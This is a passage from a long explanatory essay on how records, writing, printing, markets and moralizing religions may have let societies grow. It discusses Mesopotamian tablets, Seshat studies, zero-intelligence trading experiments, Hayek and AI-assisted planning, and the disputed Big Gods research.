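A school exercise in the same format let modern researchers work out the arithmetic. The basic unit was about 25 litres of grain, which seems to have been one labourer's ration for a month. Administrators used an artificial year of twelve months with thirty days each, so a day's ration was a thirtieth of a unit. The exercise lists six dry products:

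| Number made | Grain in each (units) | Grain needed (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1/5 | 12 |
| 120 | 1/10 | 12 |
| 120 | 1/15 | 8 |
| 300 | 1/20 | 15 |
| 600 | 1/25 | 24 |
| 6,000 | 1/30 | 200 |

These add up to 271 units. Three kinds of beer needed about 87 more, for a total of roughly 358, enough to feed 30 labourers for a year.

Anyone who knew the standard amounts could check such an account without having been at the bakery. If a storekeeper said he had issued 300 units for these loaves, a supervisor could work out that 29 were missing. Officials could also compare tablets. A set from Jemdet Nasr names 27 labourers, first in separate lists and then in a summary, and the entries match without gaps.

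The tablets don't record what happened to a storekeeper whose figures were wrong. By about 2050 BCE, Mesopotamian foremen had work quotas, and their accounts carried any shortfall forward as a debt. A record can't enforce a debt, but it lets whoever has the power to punish demand a specific amount from a specific person. That power could be brutal. The 27 labourers were probably slaves whom raiders had captured nearby, and scribes sorted such people by sex and age in the same format they used for livestock.

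### What people could do with records

The most obvious use of a record is to preserve information for longer than people can reliably remember it. *Erlenmeyer archaic* (Englund, 2024) describes a brewery account that covers 37 months in a single entry, the longest period recorded on any tablet of this age.

Records also let outsiders settle disputes. If two people disagree about a spoken promise, a judge has only their word for it, but a sealed document gives him more evidence. This is especially useful to strangers, who don't know one another's reputations. At first only palaces and temples had scribes. Merchants and other people outside the elite began to keep their own archives after about 2000 BCE, according to *Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024).

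A ruler can also send a written order further than he can travel, and the person who receives it can't easily claim to have heard something else. The surviving tablets suggest that writing wasn't invented for messages, since the oldest letters are some nine centuries younger than the oldest accounts. A Sumerian poem, however, says that a king of Uruk invented it because his messenger couldn't repeat a long message. Even with letters, Mesopotamian kings had great difficulty controlling their local governors, who knew much more than the king did about what was happening in their districts.

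Finally, writing can preserve knowledge after everyone who had it has died. Henrich's model of how small populations lose skills illustrates how much this could matter. The harder skill in the earlier example, for which a was 9 times b, needed about 4,500 learners to survive. If written instructions made it easier to copy, reducing a to 7 times b, about 600 would be enough. This is only an illustration, because the model is disputed and ancient craftsmen wrote down very little of what they knew.

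Knowledge recorded on clay survives only if people keep learning to read it. Mesopotamian scribes copied the same word lists for centuries, and those lists now help scholars read the earliest tablets. Scribes in neighbouring Iran developed their own script, proto-Elamite, and about 1,600 of their tablets survive. Englund explains in *The state of decipherment of proto-Elamite* that they stopped using the script around 3000 BCE and no later tradition carried it on. Modern scholars can follow much of the arithmetic because the number signs resemble those of Mesopotamia. For instance, they can check that herds of 22, 9, 18 and 16 animals add up to the recorded total of 65. Most of the rest is unreadable. The training of scribes, which is an institution, preserved Mesopotamian knowledge as much as the technique of writing did.

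### Did writing make states grow?

The strongest claim for writing is that societies could not grow beyond a certain size without it or something like it. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* tests this with 285 polities from Seshat, a database of past societies. It starts from Turchin and colleagues' single scale of complexity and examines the next most important pattern in the data, which accounts for 6 per cent of the differences between polities. For a given level of overall complexity, a polity scores high on this second scale if its writing, texts and money are advanced, and low if its population, capital city and territory are large.

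As complexity rose, the average score on the second scale fell, then rose, then fell again. It would have stayed flat if all these things had grown in step. The researchers infer that societies first grew mainly in size, up to what they call the Scale Threshold. After that they mainly improved their records and money, until they reached an Information Threshold and again grew mainly in size. *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, a later paper by an overlapping group, Kohler, Bird and Wolpert, suggests that growth beyond the second threshold is more or less unlimited.

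The Kansai region of Japan, for example, was just short of the Information Threshold in about 400 CE and had passed it by 500. By 600 it had a palace, a national treasury, a script and a tax system modelled on China's, and a law code. But its rulers were also gaining territory throughout the fifth and sixth centuries, so we can't tell from this case whether better records allowed the expansion or followed from it.

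The last stage may also reflect a limit in the scoring. A society that already has books and coins can't score much higher for writing or money, while its population can keep growing. The researchers warn that such a ceiling might explain why the most complex societies in the data look so alike. It could also explain why growth in size seems to dominate again at the end.

The claim that small societies don't develop sophisticated records is also doubtful. The sample leaves out the Maya, who had a full writing system and lived in many rival kingdoms. Easter Islanders, who numbered at most several thousand, may have invented a script independently, although nobody has deciphered it and some scholars think they got the idea from European visitors.

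Opie and Atkinson also used their family tree of languages to study taxes and writing. Growing grain made a society more likely to raise taxes later. Writing was more likely to appear in societies that already raised taxes, and states that had writing did not lose it. This suggests that rulers adopted writing to record the taxes they were already collecting. The researchers caution that some samples were small and that the results depend on their model's assumptions. A family tree of languages may also be less suited to studying writing than farming, because scripts often pass between people who speak unrelated languages, as from China to Japan.

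Even if states came first, writing could have made them stronger. Benati and colleagues looked for this effect in 32 places in Mesopotamia and western Iran between about 3450 and 2900 BCE. After a place adopted full writing, it tended to have more and larger government buildings, and more seals showing officials at work, so writing seems to have helped rulers administer and build. There is no sign that it helped them fight, since places that adopted it were no more likely to have fortifications or metal weapons afterward. Those were associated with an earlier kind of tablet that recorded only a number and a type of goods.

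But religious elites ran the places that adopted writing, and once the researchers account for this, only the link with the seals remains. Perhaps writing made temples better at governing, but it is equally possible that powerful temples would have put up large buildings anyway and also happened to employ scribes. The study is a draft with a small sample, and archaeologists are more likely to find tablets where they have dug up large offices, which alone would produce some of the correlation. The study does count against the simple theory that places adopted writing because they needed it, since neither a place's size nor its distance from Uruk predicted whether it would adopt the new script.

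### States without writing

Some large states never developed writing. The Asante empire controlled much of what is now Ghana in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and the Inca ruled perhaps ten million people along more than 3,000 kilometres of the Andes. The Inca example makes it very hard to argue that a large state needs a script.

The Inca did keep records, on knotted cords called quipus. A quipu has a main cord with many others hanging from it. On most quipus, the type of knot and its position stand for units, tens, hundreds and so on, and the colour of a cord may show what its maker was counting. Gary Urton and Carrie Brezine reported in 2005 that some quipus from a site near Lima were linked in the same way as the tablets from Jemdet Nasr, with the numbers on several cords adding up to a number on another quipu. Quipus could also persuade outsiders. In 1561, Andean lords went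 to a Spanish court in Lima with quipus that listed what the Spaniards had taken from them or received as gifts since the 1530s.

The Inca could store information on knotted cords called quipus, check it, and send it along their roads with runners, who could explain anything the knots left out. Quipus probably did less to preserve knowledge for people who had never met their makers. Some don't seem to record numbers, and nobody today can read those.

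In the Seshat data, Cuzco, the Inca capital, is the only place in the Americas that passes the Information Threshold, yet its score for records and money is very low for its overall complexity. It looks like an exception to the idea that better information has to come before further growth, unless the database scores quipus too low. Both are probably partly true. Large states seem to need some way of recording what people owe, though not necessarily writing.

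The threshold researchers suspect that so few societies in the Americas grew large enough to need writing mainly because they lacked animals that could carry riders or heavy loads. The Inca did have llamas, which could carry goods.

### Printing

The effects of printing are easier to measure, because historians know when each European city got its first press and roughly how many people lived there. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), Jeremiah Dittmar compared cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. The two groups had grown at about the same rate before printing arrived. From 1500 to 1600, the cities with presses grew about 60 per cent faster.

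Because printers might have picked cities with good prospects, Dittmar used the distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg had set up his press in about 1450. The first printers learned the trade there and spread outwards, so a city close to Mainz was more likely to get a press early, whatever its prospects. Cities with early presses still had an advantage. One likely reason is that printers sold cheap textbooks on arithmetic and bookkeeping, which merchants used to train their staff.

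Distance from Mainz is an imperfect test because cities near it shared other things, including early exposure to the Protestant Reformation, which printing helped to spread. European cities of this period also grew mostly by drawing people from the countryside, so faster growth in one city is good evidence that a press made it more attractive, but much weaker evidence that Europe as a whole became more productive.

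China had printing centuries before Europe did. Benati and colleagues describe work by David Stasavage and others on how Buddhist monks, competing with Taoists and Confucians, developed woodblock printing. The Chinese state then used printing to recruit a large bureaucracy from a wider pool of talent. The Ottoman Empire had almost no printing in Arabic script until the 1720s. The economist Jared Rubin argues that the sultans depended on religious authorities for legitimacy, and that those authorities used their influence to keep the press out.

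## How do markets and the division of labour achieve what no participant could plan?

Markets coordinate far more strangers than kings and scribes did through orders and accounts. Nobody is in charge, and most participants know almost nothing about what the others are doing. If human power can grow without people becoming cleverer, we should expect to see it in markets.

### Pins, nails and a coat

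In *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith (1776) described a small workshop where ten men made pins. They split the work into about eighteen operations, with one man drawing out the wire, another straightening it, a third cutting it, and so on. Together they made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could not have made twenty a day, and perhaps not even one. On his figures, output per person was at least 240 times higher in the workshop.

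The ten men's training and machinery also contributed to this, but Smith argued that the division of labour had led to both. Men who did one job all day got quicker at it, wasted no time changing tools, and were more likely to think of a machine that would help. Smith's nail-making example shows the effect of practice more clearly. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make only two or three hundred bad ones a day, while boys who had done no other work made over 2,300. The boys had far more developed ability in this one narrow skill, though they weren't born cleverer than the blacksmith.

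Smith also noticed that farmers couldn't divide their work as finely as pin makers, because ploughing, sowing and reaping come at different times of year. Most people farmed until recently, so for most of the Holocene the division of labour may have added much less to human power than the pin workshop suggests.

The workshop's owner could see and plan all of its work, but no one could do the same for Smith's other example, a labourer's coarse woollen coat. Making the coat took shepherds, spinners, dyers and weavers, sailors who fetched the dyes, and the miners and smelters who supplied metal for the shepherd's shears. None of them could have listed all the others. In *Wealth of Nations*, Smith denied that the division of labour was originally "the effect of any human wisdom". He thought it grew out of people's inclination to trade.

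### Trading with someone who is better at everything

People would gain from trade even if nobody got quicker with practice, as the economist David Ricardo argued in 1817. In an invented example, Ruth can catch 12 fish or weave 6 baskets in a day, and Sam can catch 4 fish or weave 4 baskets. Ruth is better at both, but she can still gain by trading fish for Sam's baskets, because in the time it takes to weave a basket she could catch two fish and he could catch only one.

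But Ruth gives up two fish for every basket she weaves, because she could have caught two in the same time. Sam gives up only one, so he has what economists call a comparative advantage in baskets. Suppose each has ten days. Without trade, each spends five days fishing and five weaving. If they trade, Sam weaves for all ten days, while Ruth fishes for eight and weaves for two. Sam then gives Ruth 18 baskets in exchange for 27 fish.

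| | Alone | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60 fish, 30 baskets | 69 fish, 30 baskets |
| Sam | 20 fish, 20 baskets | 27 fish, 22 baskets |
| Total | 80 fish, 50 baskets | 96 fish, 52 baskets |

Both end up with more, though neither works faster or longer. The gain is modest compared with that in pin-making, but specialists also improve with practice, and traders often bring home ideas along with goods.

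Sam and Ruth don't have to know much to trade. The price is one and a half fish per basket. Sam sells because he gives up fewer fish than that to make a basket, and Ruth buys because she would give up more. Sam never needs to find out how fast Ruth can fish.

### Prices and planners

The socialist calculation debate was a long dispute over whether an economy can do without such prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, trace it to the economist Ludwig von Mises, who argued in 1920 that central planning could not work. If the state owns every mine and factory, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no genuine prices. The planners then can't tell whether it is more wasteful to build a railway with more steel or more labour.

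Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could set the prices themselves. A central board would announce a price for each good. Factory managers would be told to treat that price as fixed, produce as cheaply as they could, and expand until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price if shops ran out and lower it if stock piled up. Lange pointed out that markets also find prices by trial and error, so the board would need no more knowledge than a market requires.

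Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that planners would lack most of the knowledge they needed. They would lack facts such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty, even if a committee of experts might well command the relevant science. Often only people on the spot know these facts, which change daily and are lost when officials combine them into statistics. The people who know them should therefore make the decisions, but they also need to know how their decisions affect everyone else.

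Hayek argued that prices give people enough information to coordinate. Suppose a tin mine closes and the price of tin rises from 10 to 12. A manufacturer who can replace tin with something that costs 11 will switch, while one whose best substitute costs 20 will keep using tin. The people who can most easily do without tin give it up, and none of them has to know that a mine has closed. Some will buy more of the substitutes, raising the prices of those too, and so the adjustment spreads. Hayek called it a "marvel" that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without an order.

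Lange returned to the dispute in a 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*. He suggested that a computer could now solve the economy's equations in less than a second, and that the market was a slow calculating device from before the electronic age. This answers the objection that planners couldn't do the sums, but not Hayek's question of how the right numbers would get into the computer. Lange's earlier proposal is the better reply because it leaves many decisions with managers. It also concedes that an economy needs something like prices. But the board would have to revise an enormous number of prices, and a manager who doesn't own the factory has less reason to take risks or admit how cheaply he could produce.

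The Soviet Union planned most of its production centrally, suffered chronic shortages, and still built the most powerful bomb ever tested. A government that puts one goal far above the others can achieve it without much help from markets. Hayek's argument for markets is strongest where millions of people want different things and conditions keep changing.

### Traders who don't think

Economists can test part of this in a classroom. The experimenter gives each seller a private cost and each buyer a private value. If a seller with a cost of $34 sells to a buyer with a value of $100, they gain $66 between them, whatever price they agree on. Efficiency is the traders' total gain as a share of the maximum possible. The equilibrium price is the price at which buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell.

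Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, describe two early market experiments that had different results. In 1948, Edward Chamberlin let buyers and sellers meet at random and bargain. Prices jumped about and the traders missed much of the possible gain. In 1962, Vernon Smith used a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers publicly announce bids and offers, and anyone can accept one at any time. Prices quickly approached the equilibrium, although no trader knew what it was, and the traders made nearly all the possible gain. Smith got this improvement by changing the rules of trading, without having to find cleverer traders.

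Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder then removed almost all the thinking from trading. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that the idea came from a computer trading course he taught after the 1987 stock market crash. His students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his. He and Gode gave them a program with a single line of code. As a seller, it picked a random price between its cost and $200, and as a buyer, it picked one between zero and its value. It had no memory and no strategy for getting a good deal.

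Gode and Sunder filled a market with twelve copies of the program, six buying and six selling. The market was about 99 per cent efficient, virtually the same as a market of students. They assumed they had made a mistake and spent months looking for it. They found plenty of bugs, but none that changed the result, which they published in 1993. They also tried random programs that could trade at a loss. In *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, a review of this research, Ladley (2012) puts the efficiency of those markets at no more than about 90 per cent.

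### What the rules supply

A simple case shows how rules can replace some thinking. Suppose one item is for sale. One buyer values it at 1, and each of a large crowd of others values it at v, which is less than 1. If somebody hands it out at random, it will almost certainly go to one of the crowd, so efficiency is about v, which could be close to zero.

Now add the rule that the highest bidder gets the item and has to pay, and let everybody bid at random up to their own value. In a large crowd, somebody will bid almost v. The buyer who values the item most will win only by bidding more than that, which has a probability of 1 − v. So the wrong person gets it with probability v, and when that happens the loss is 1 − v:

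expected loss = v(1 − v)

The average loss is never more than a quarter. Buyers who value the item very little can hardly ever outbid the one who values it most, and little is lost when the winner values it nearly as much. Efficiency therefore can't fall below 75 per cent on average, however large the crowd. Sunder reports the same minimum for markets with these rules, and says that it rises to 81 per cent if sellers name prices too. Giving traders several chances to bid and letting them see one another's bids also help.

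*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeats Gode and Sunder's experiment and finds that the result depends on a rule that had gone unnoticed. Each sale cancelled all the other bids and offers, so the programs had to keep naming new prices.

### How much thought is left

Random traders get the goods to roughly the right people, but they don't reliably find the right price. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the average price random traders reach can be far from the equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical. If ten buyers each value an item at 100 and twenty sellers each have a cost of 50, sellers who paid attention would undercut one another until the price was close to 50. Random sellers don't react, so sales happen anywhere between 50 and 100. Every buyer still gets an item and efficiency is perfect, but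 buyers pay more on average than the equilibrium price.

Cliff and Bruten gave their own programs a simple form of learning, and these came much closer to human results. Gjerstad and Shachat make a similar criticism of the original experiment. They found that the standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 for the random programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that estimated from past trades how likely an offer was to succeed. So finding a stable price takes some learning, though apparently not much.

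Their other, more fundamental objection is that refusing to trade at a loss is a form of rational behaviour, and that the traders supplied it, not the market. Gode and Sunder had described this limit on each program as a budget constraint, which a market could enforce. Gjerstad and Shachat seem right, because no market can stop a buyer from paying more than something is worth to her if nobody else knows what it is worth to her. Sunder now calls the limit a very weak kind of individual rationality, which is more defensible.

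It is weak only because the experimenter tells every trader exactly what an item costs or is worth. A real manufacturer may need years of experience to know what a new machine would be worth to him, and this is the local knowledge that Hayek thought so valuable. Random programs also couldn't have invented the pin. These experiments show that people can coordinate well without understanding the economy as a whole, but not that they could do so without understanding their own business.

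Ability also affects who gets the gains. Cliff says in *ZIP60* that his learning programs earned more than human traders when they competed in the same market. Efficiency measures only the total gain, so a market could be almost perfectly efficient while its more able traders took most of that gain, which would matter a great deal for power over other people.

### Coordination costs, firms and knowledge

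Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limited the division of labour, since a village can't keep a full-time pin-maker busy. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that the cost of coordinating specialists is often a tighter limit. For example, a large city has many paediatricians with much the same skills, even though it has enough patients for each to specialise further. Specialists have to agree on what to do, fit their work together and trust one another not to shirk, which gets harder as their number grows.

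Suppose, in an invented example in the spirit of their model, that each of n specialists produces 10√n but loses n of it to coordination. Output per person, 10√n − n, is highest at 25 specialists, when it is also 25. If better knowledge doubles the first term, the best number of specialists rises to 100, and output per person to 100. If better institutions instead halve the loss to coordination for any given number of specialists, the best number is again 100, and output per person rises to 50. In this model, knowledge and institutions both allow more specialisation, and each raises output more when people have more of the other, so it would be hard to say afterwards which of them caused the growth.

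People also avoid markets when using them costs too much. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well. He answered that finding a price and negotiating a contract for every small task is expensive, so it can be cheaper to hire somebody and tell them what to do. In the pin workshop, for example, the man who cut the wire didn't sell it to the man who pointed it. By this reasoning, a firm should grow until doing one more task itself costs as much as buying it from outside.

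In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars looking at the earth through a telescope that showed firms in green and market transactions as red lines between them. He thought the visitor would see mostly green. Much of what we credit to markets happens inside organisations where people follow instructions. This is consistent with Hayek's argument, because competition can show which plans work, but it means that planning and markets have grown together.

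### Hard sums and missing prices

An economy with many goods may never reach prices at which supply equals demand for all of them at once, though textbooks often assume it will. In 1960, Herbert Scarf described a simple economy in which raising the price of whatever was scarce and lowering the price of whatever was plentiful would make prices cycle for ever. Lange's planning board would have had the same trouble, since it was meant to adjust prices in the same way. Leonid Hurwicz later showed that people can also gain by misreporting what they want.

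Since the 2000s, computer scientists have shown that for many kinds of preferences, finding an equilibrium belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly when they get large. If no computer can find the equilibrium prices in a reasonable time, it is hard to see how a market could. Real markets probably never reach a full equilibrium, but Robert Axtell argued in *The Complexity of Exchange* (2005) that they don't have to. If people keep making trades that benefit both sides, they can use up the possible gains fairly quickly, although who ends up rich may depend on who met whom first. This is a more modest and more believable claim than that markets reach equilibrium.

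Some of the good laboratory results also fail to carry over to other kinds of market. Sunder notes that efficiency falls when traders carry stocks of goods between several linked markets. Markets for things that people can resell do worse. Ladley describes experiments with an asset that pays a dividend each period and therefore loses value as fewer payments remain. Traders often pay far too much for it early on, and then the price crashes.

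Prices also leave out costs and benefits that nobody has to pay for. The price of coal covered the cost of mining it but not the harm its smoke did to other people, so users burned too much. Innovators, by contrast, miss out on much of the benefit they create, because other people can copy useful ideas without paying for them. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created. A market left to itself will therefore tend to produce too little new knowledge, which long-run growth depends on most. This may help to explain why people traded busily for thousands of years, in Rome and the Yangzi delta among other places, without an industrial revolution.

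### If the centre could know more

Hayek's case rests on two human limits. People can't easily pass on what they know, and no single mind could handle it all if they did. In a chapter for a volume on the economics of very powerful AI, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could ease both limits. AI can learn from sales records or transcripts of experienced staff at work, and so copy knowledge that used to stay in people's heads. It can also take in far more information at once than a manager can.

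Their model compares a company in which headquarters owns all N branches with an arrangement in which the managers own them. Local owners have a stronger reason to learn their trade, because they could still profit from it if they left. Headquarters can make the branches work together. Let λ be the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort is when headquarters coordinates the branches, and α the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could keep alone. If headquarters can handle the information from only K branches, central ownership is certain to do better when

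λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 branches and α equal to 0.2, a headquarters that can handle 25 branches needs coordination to make effort about 4.8 times more valuable, compared with only 1.2 times for one that can handle all 100. This applies only if local knowledge can be communicated. If it can't, Hayek's answer holds in the model, and the managers should own the branches.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of the shift in retailing. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples. In 1987, Walmart began linking its stores by satellite to headquarters, where managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Mergers and cheaper imports could explain some of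 that rise, nearly all of which happened before modern AI. Walmart also still buys from independent suppliers and has to compete with other shops on price, so its success is evidence that firms can grow bigger, but not that an economy can do without markets.

They acknowledge several reasons why decisions might stay dispersed. Software copes badly with rare situations its data hardly cover, signals take time to travel, and voters may insist that people make certain decisions. Contracts can't cover every possibility, and AI systems acting for many owners would create new situations faster than people do now. A central planner with far more computing power than Lange imagined might therefore also have a far more complicated economy to plan.

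## Did moralizing religions make large societies possible?

Officials and traders rely on strangers keeping their word when nobody is looking. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan and his colleagues proposed that religion helped, because people who believe a god sees and punishes wrongdoing have a reason to be honest even with someone they will never meet again.

### How the belief is supposed to work

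Suppose a merchant can gain 10 coins by selling watered wine to a stranger, with a 5 per cent chance of being caught and fined 100. The fine costs him 5 coins on average, so he still profits by cheating. Now suppose he also believes, with considerable doubt, that a god punishes cheats. If he sees a 10 per cent chance of a divine punishment as bad as losing 100 coins, his expected cost rises to 15 coins, and he does better by being honest.

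According to the rest of the hypothesis, belief in such gods helps groups prosper, and the belief spreads with them. *Religion and Morality*, a review of the field, describes these gods as an "eye in the sky" that restrains cheats and free riders, who benefit from cooperation without contributing. Norenzayan thinks people were already inclined to believe in spirits, because they readily see purpose in nature and imagine minds without bodies, and that competition between groups then favoured belief in spirits who watched and punished.

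The claim has become more modest. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Big Gods and big science* that in Norenzayan's 2013 version, moralizing religious beliefs drove the first rise of large societies. By 2016, the claim was that these beliefs were one of several things that helped such societies hold together and keep growing.

### What counts as a moralizing god?

A moralizing god punishes people for how they treat one another, whereas many gods punish only offences against themselves, such as a missed sacrifice. Researchers use the narrow term "moralizing high god" for a god who created or governs the universe and actively enforces human morality, like the God of Christianity and Islam. The wider term "broad supernatural punishment" also covers punishment by lesser gods, spirits and impersonal forces such as karma.

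The date when a society first had a moralizing religion can shift by centuries depending on which beliefs count as one. Romans believed by about 500 BCE that their gods punished people who broke oaths, almost a thousand years before Christianity became their official religion.

### The dispute over missing data

*Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, a 2019 letter in *Nature* by Whitehouse, François and colleagues, used the Seshat database to test whether complex societies or moralizing gods came first. It covered 414 societies in 30 regions and counted both versions of the belief. In the 12 regions where the researchers could measure social complexity before and after the first moralizing god appeared, complexity had risen more than five times faster before than after. In ten of the 12, the god appeared within a century of the society reaching a level of complexity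 typical of about a million people. The researchers concluded that such gods did not create large societies, although they might have helped to hold together empires of many peoples.

Beheim, Atkinson, Norenzayan and colleagues (2021) found a serious problem with this in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*. For 490 of the 801 observations in the statistical tests, Seshat's coders had recorded that they did not know, or suspected that nobody could know, whether people believed in a moralizing god. Whitehouse and colleagues counted every one of these as a society without such a god, and did not say so in the letter.

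An invented valley shows what this does:

| Century | People | Moralizing god in fact? | Written evidence | Unknown counted as absent | Unknown left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | No | None | Absent | – |
| 2 | 5,000 | Yes | None | Absent | – |
| 3 | 50,000 | Yes | None | Absent | – |
| 4 | 400,000 | Yes | None | Absent | – |
| 5 | 1,500,000 | Yes | Yes | Present | Present |
| 6 | 2,000,000 | Yes | Yes | Present | Present |

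In fact, the population grew fivefold before people adopted the god and 400-fold afterwards. If we count unknowns as absences, the population seems to have grown 1,500-fold before the god and by only a third afterwards. Large societies are more likely to have writing, so this mistake will make gods seem to follow growth almost everywhere. Leaving out the unknowns doesn't reveal the truth either, because the valley would have left exactly the same records if its people had adopted the god in century 5.

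The real data also contained very few known absences of moralizing religion. Seshat recorded a known absence before the first known presence in only one of the 12 regions, the middle Yellow River valley in China. Beheim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between an observation being unknown and its being counted as an absence, which implies that only about a dozen of the 801 observations were known absences.

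They also showed that the result was fragile. When they moved each god's first appearance back by a century, complexity rose faster after the god appeared than before. In six regions, the first recorded god had arrived with conquerors or missionaries. Seshat assigned a conquered region the population of the empire that took it, so the recorded population of the Deccan in India rose from a few thousand to around 20 million in a century. The tests counted this jump as growth before the god appeared, though the same army had brought both. Without those six regions, growth before and after the god's appearance did not clearly differ.

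This was enough to overturn the 2019 conclusion, but it is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Beheim and colleagues estimated that moralizing gods had appeared about 950 years before the first record of them. A statistical model fitted to hundreds of presences and a dozen absences will tend to predict that gods were present wherever it is applied.

### The retraction and the second attempt

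Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the letter in July 2021. Retraction Watch (2021) reported that the team's own reanalysis had weakened its conclusions. But in a corrected and extended version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues (2022) maintain that fixing the errors did not significantly change the main findings.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021) give the fullest account of the new method in a companion paper, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*. They replaced the yes-or-no question with seven features of a religion, such as whether punishment is certain, whether it falls on the guilty individual, and whether commoners share the belief. A religion with all seven scores 1, and each missing feature halves the score. When good evidence showed that a feature was absent at some date, they assumed it had been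 absent earlier too, unless a conquest, a migration or close contact with another culture might have changed things. They also ran the analysis without the uncertain cases.

In the nineteen regions that reached a complexity score typical of a society of 200,000 people, the big rise in moralizing religion came about 300 years later on average. Turchin and colleagues then tested whether a high religion score in one century predicted more complexity in the next. A religion score one standard deviation higher was followed by complexity 0.038 standard deviations lower, with a margin of error from about −0.08 to just above zero. The test should also have detected an effect if moralizing gods only helped keep large states from collapsing, since those states would have been more complex a century later than similar ones without such gods.

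Turchin and colleagues then tried using the earliest sign of any of the seven features, which appeared on average about a thousand years before fully moralizing religion, but the result was the same. War and farming, which had already predicted the growth of states, also predicted moralizing religion, so Turchin and colleagues think they caused both. The earlier doubt about whether cavalry stands in for something else applies here too.

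Benjamin Purzycki and other critics still objected that the inferred absences did not rest on the historical record, and used a simulation to argue that the method could not identify causes. Turchin and colleagues replied that they had published more than 400 pages of evidence and reasoning for their codes, and that the simulation made unrealistic assumptions. The new work is much better than the retracted letter because it distinguishes inferred absences from unknowns, and its result holds when the inferences are removed. But any error from carrying absences back to earlier periods makes moralizing gods appear later than they did, and leaving out uncertain cases favours well-documented societies.

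Anthropologists have also found that beliefs about spirits punishing moral offences are common in small societies, which casts doubt on databases that record few such beliefs there. But if small societies often had these beliefs, the beliefs still can't explain why only some societies became large.

### Family trees in the Pacific

Researchers can also study unwritten beliefs by placing cultures on a family tree of languages, as Opie and Atkinson did for grain and states. The Austronesian languages, spoken from Madagascar to Easter Island, form one such tree. If a belief promotes political complexity, cultures that held it should have become politically complex at a higher rate than cultures that did not.

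Watts, Greenhill and colleagues (2015), in *Broad supernatural punishment but not moralizing high gods*, applied this to 96 Austronesian cultures. Belief in broad supernatural punishment tended to come before political complexity, while belief in moralizing high gods came after it. This supports the wide version of the hypothesis and counts against the narrow one.

Such trees can be accurate. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* describes one that implied early Oceanic people lived in small local communities, as archaeologists had found. But archaeologists can't check a belief about punishment in the same way. Societies can also borrow gods from their neighbours, as they can scripts. *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion* found that high gods and ancestor worship fitted a family tree worse than any other trait it examined, though an earlier study of Bantu and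 Austronesian peoples found that high gods changed slowly. Many complex Pacific societies were chiefdoms of thousands of people, so we can learn little from them about empires of millions.

### Coins for a distant stranger

Researchers can test whether belief affects how people behave today. Purzycki and colleagues tested this in 2016 with 591 people in eight communities. Martin Lang and colleagues extended the work in 2019 to 2,228 people in 15 societies, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to townspeople in India.

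In one game, a player gets 30 coins, a die with two possible results, and two cups, one for the player and one for an anonymous person of the same religion who lives far away. For each coin, the player silently chooses a cup and then rolls the die. One result means the coin goes into the chosen cup, and the other means it goes into the opposite one. Only the player knows which cup they chose, so nobody else can tell whether a coin went into the wrong cup. But an honest player will put 15 coins in the stranger's cup on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. A player who leaves the stranger 12 coins may therefore be honest, but if a hundred players average 12, some of them almost certainly cheated.

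Lang and colleagues found that people who rated their god as more knowing and more punishing gave slightly more to the stranger. How much they thought the god cared about theft, lying and murder made no consistent difference. Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023), in *Gods are watching and so what?*, suspected that fixed questions might not capture what people believed, so they used people's own lists of what angered their god. Each game had over a thousand players. In a few places, people who listed only moral offences gave the stranger about 1.5 more coins out of 30 (5 percentage points) than people who listed none. Even in those places, the true effect could have been zero, and there was no reliable effect across the 15 societies.

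These results fit the idea that people behave better when they think a god is watching, but they don't support the further claim that it matters whether the god cares about morality, as a moralizing god does. Bendixen and colleagues suggest that players may not have thought their god would care about a coin game. The games also don't show whether belief causes the better behavior, because people who like following rules may be more inclined to believe in a god who enforces them.

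### Reminding people of God

An experimenter can get around this last problem by deciding at random who thinks about God. In 2007, Azim Shariff and Norenzayan did this with a technique called priming. They had people unscramble sentences, some of which contained words such as "God" and "divine", and then divide ten dollars with a stranger. People who had seen the religious words gave $4.22 on average, and the others gave $1.84.

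That experiment had only 50 participants. When Charles Gomes and Michael McCullough repeated it in 2015 with several hundred, the religious words had no detectable effect. Shariff and colleagues pooled 93 priming studies and found an effect among religious people, but other researchers showed that it could disappear, depending on how they corrected for unpublished studies that had found no effect. Field results are also mixed. Bendixen and colleagues report that reminders of supernatural punishment made the Ik of Uganda more generous to a needy neighbour, but another study found no clear link between belief in such punishment and donations.

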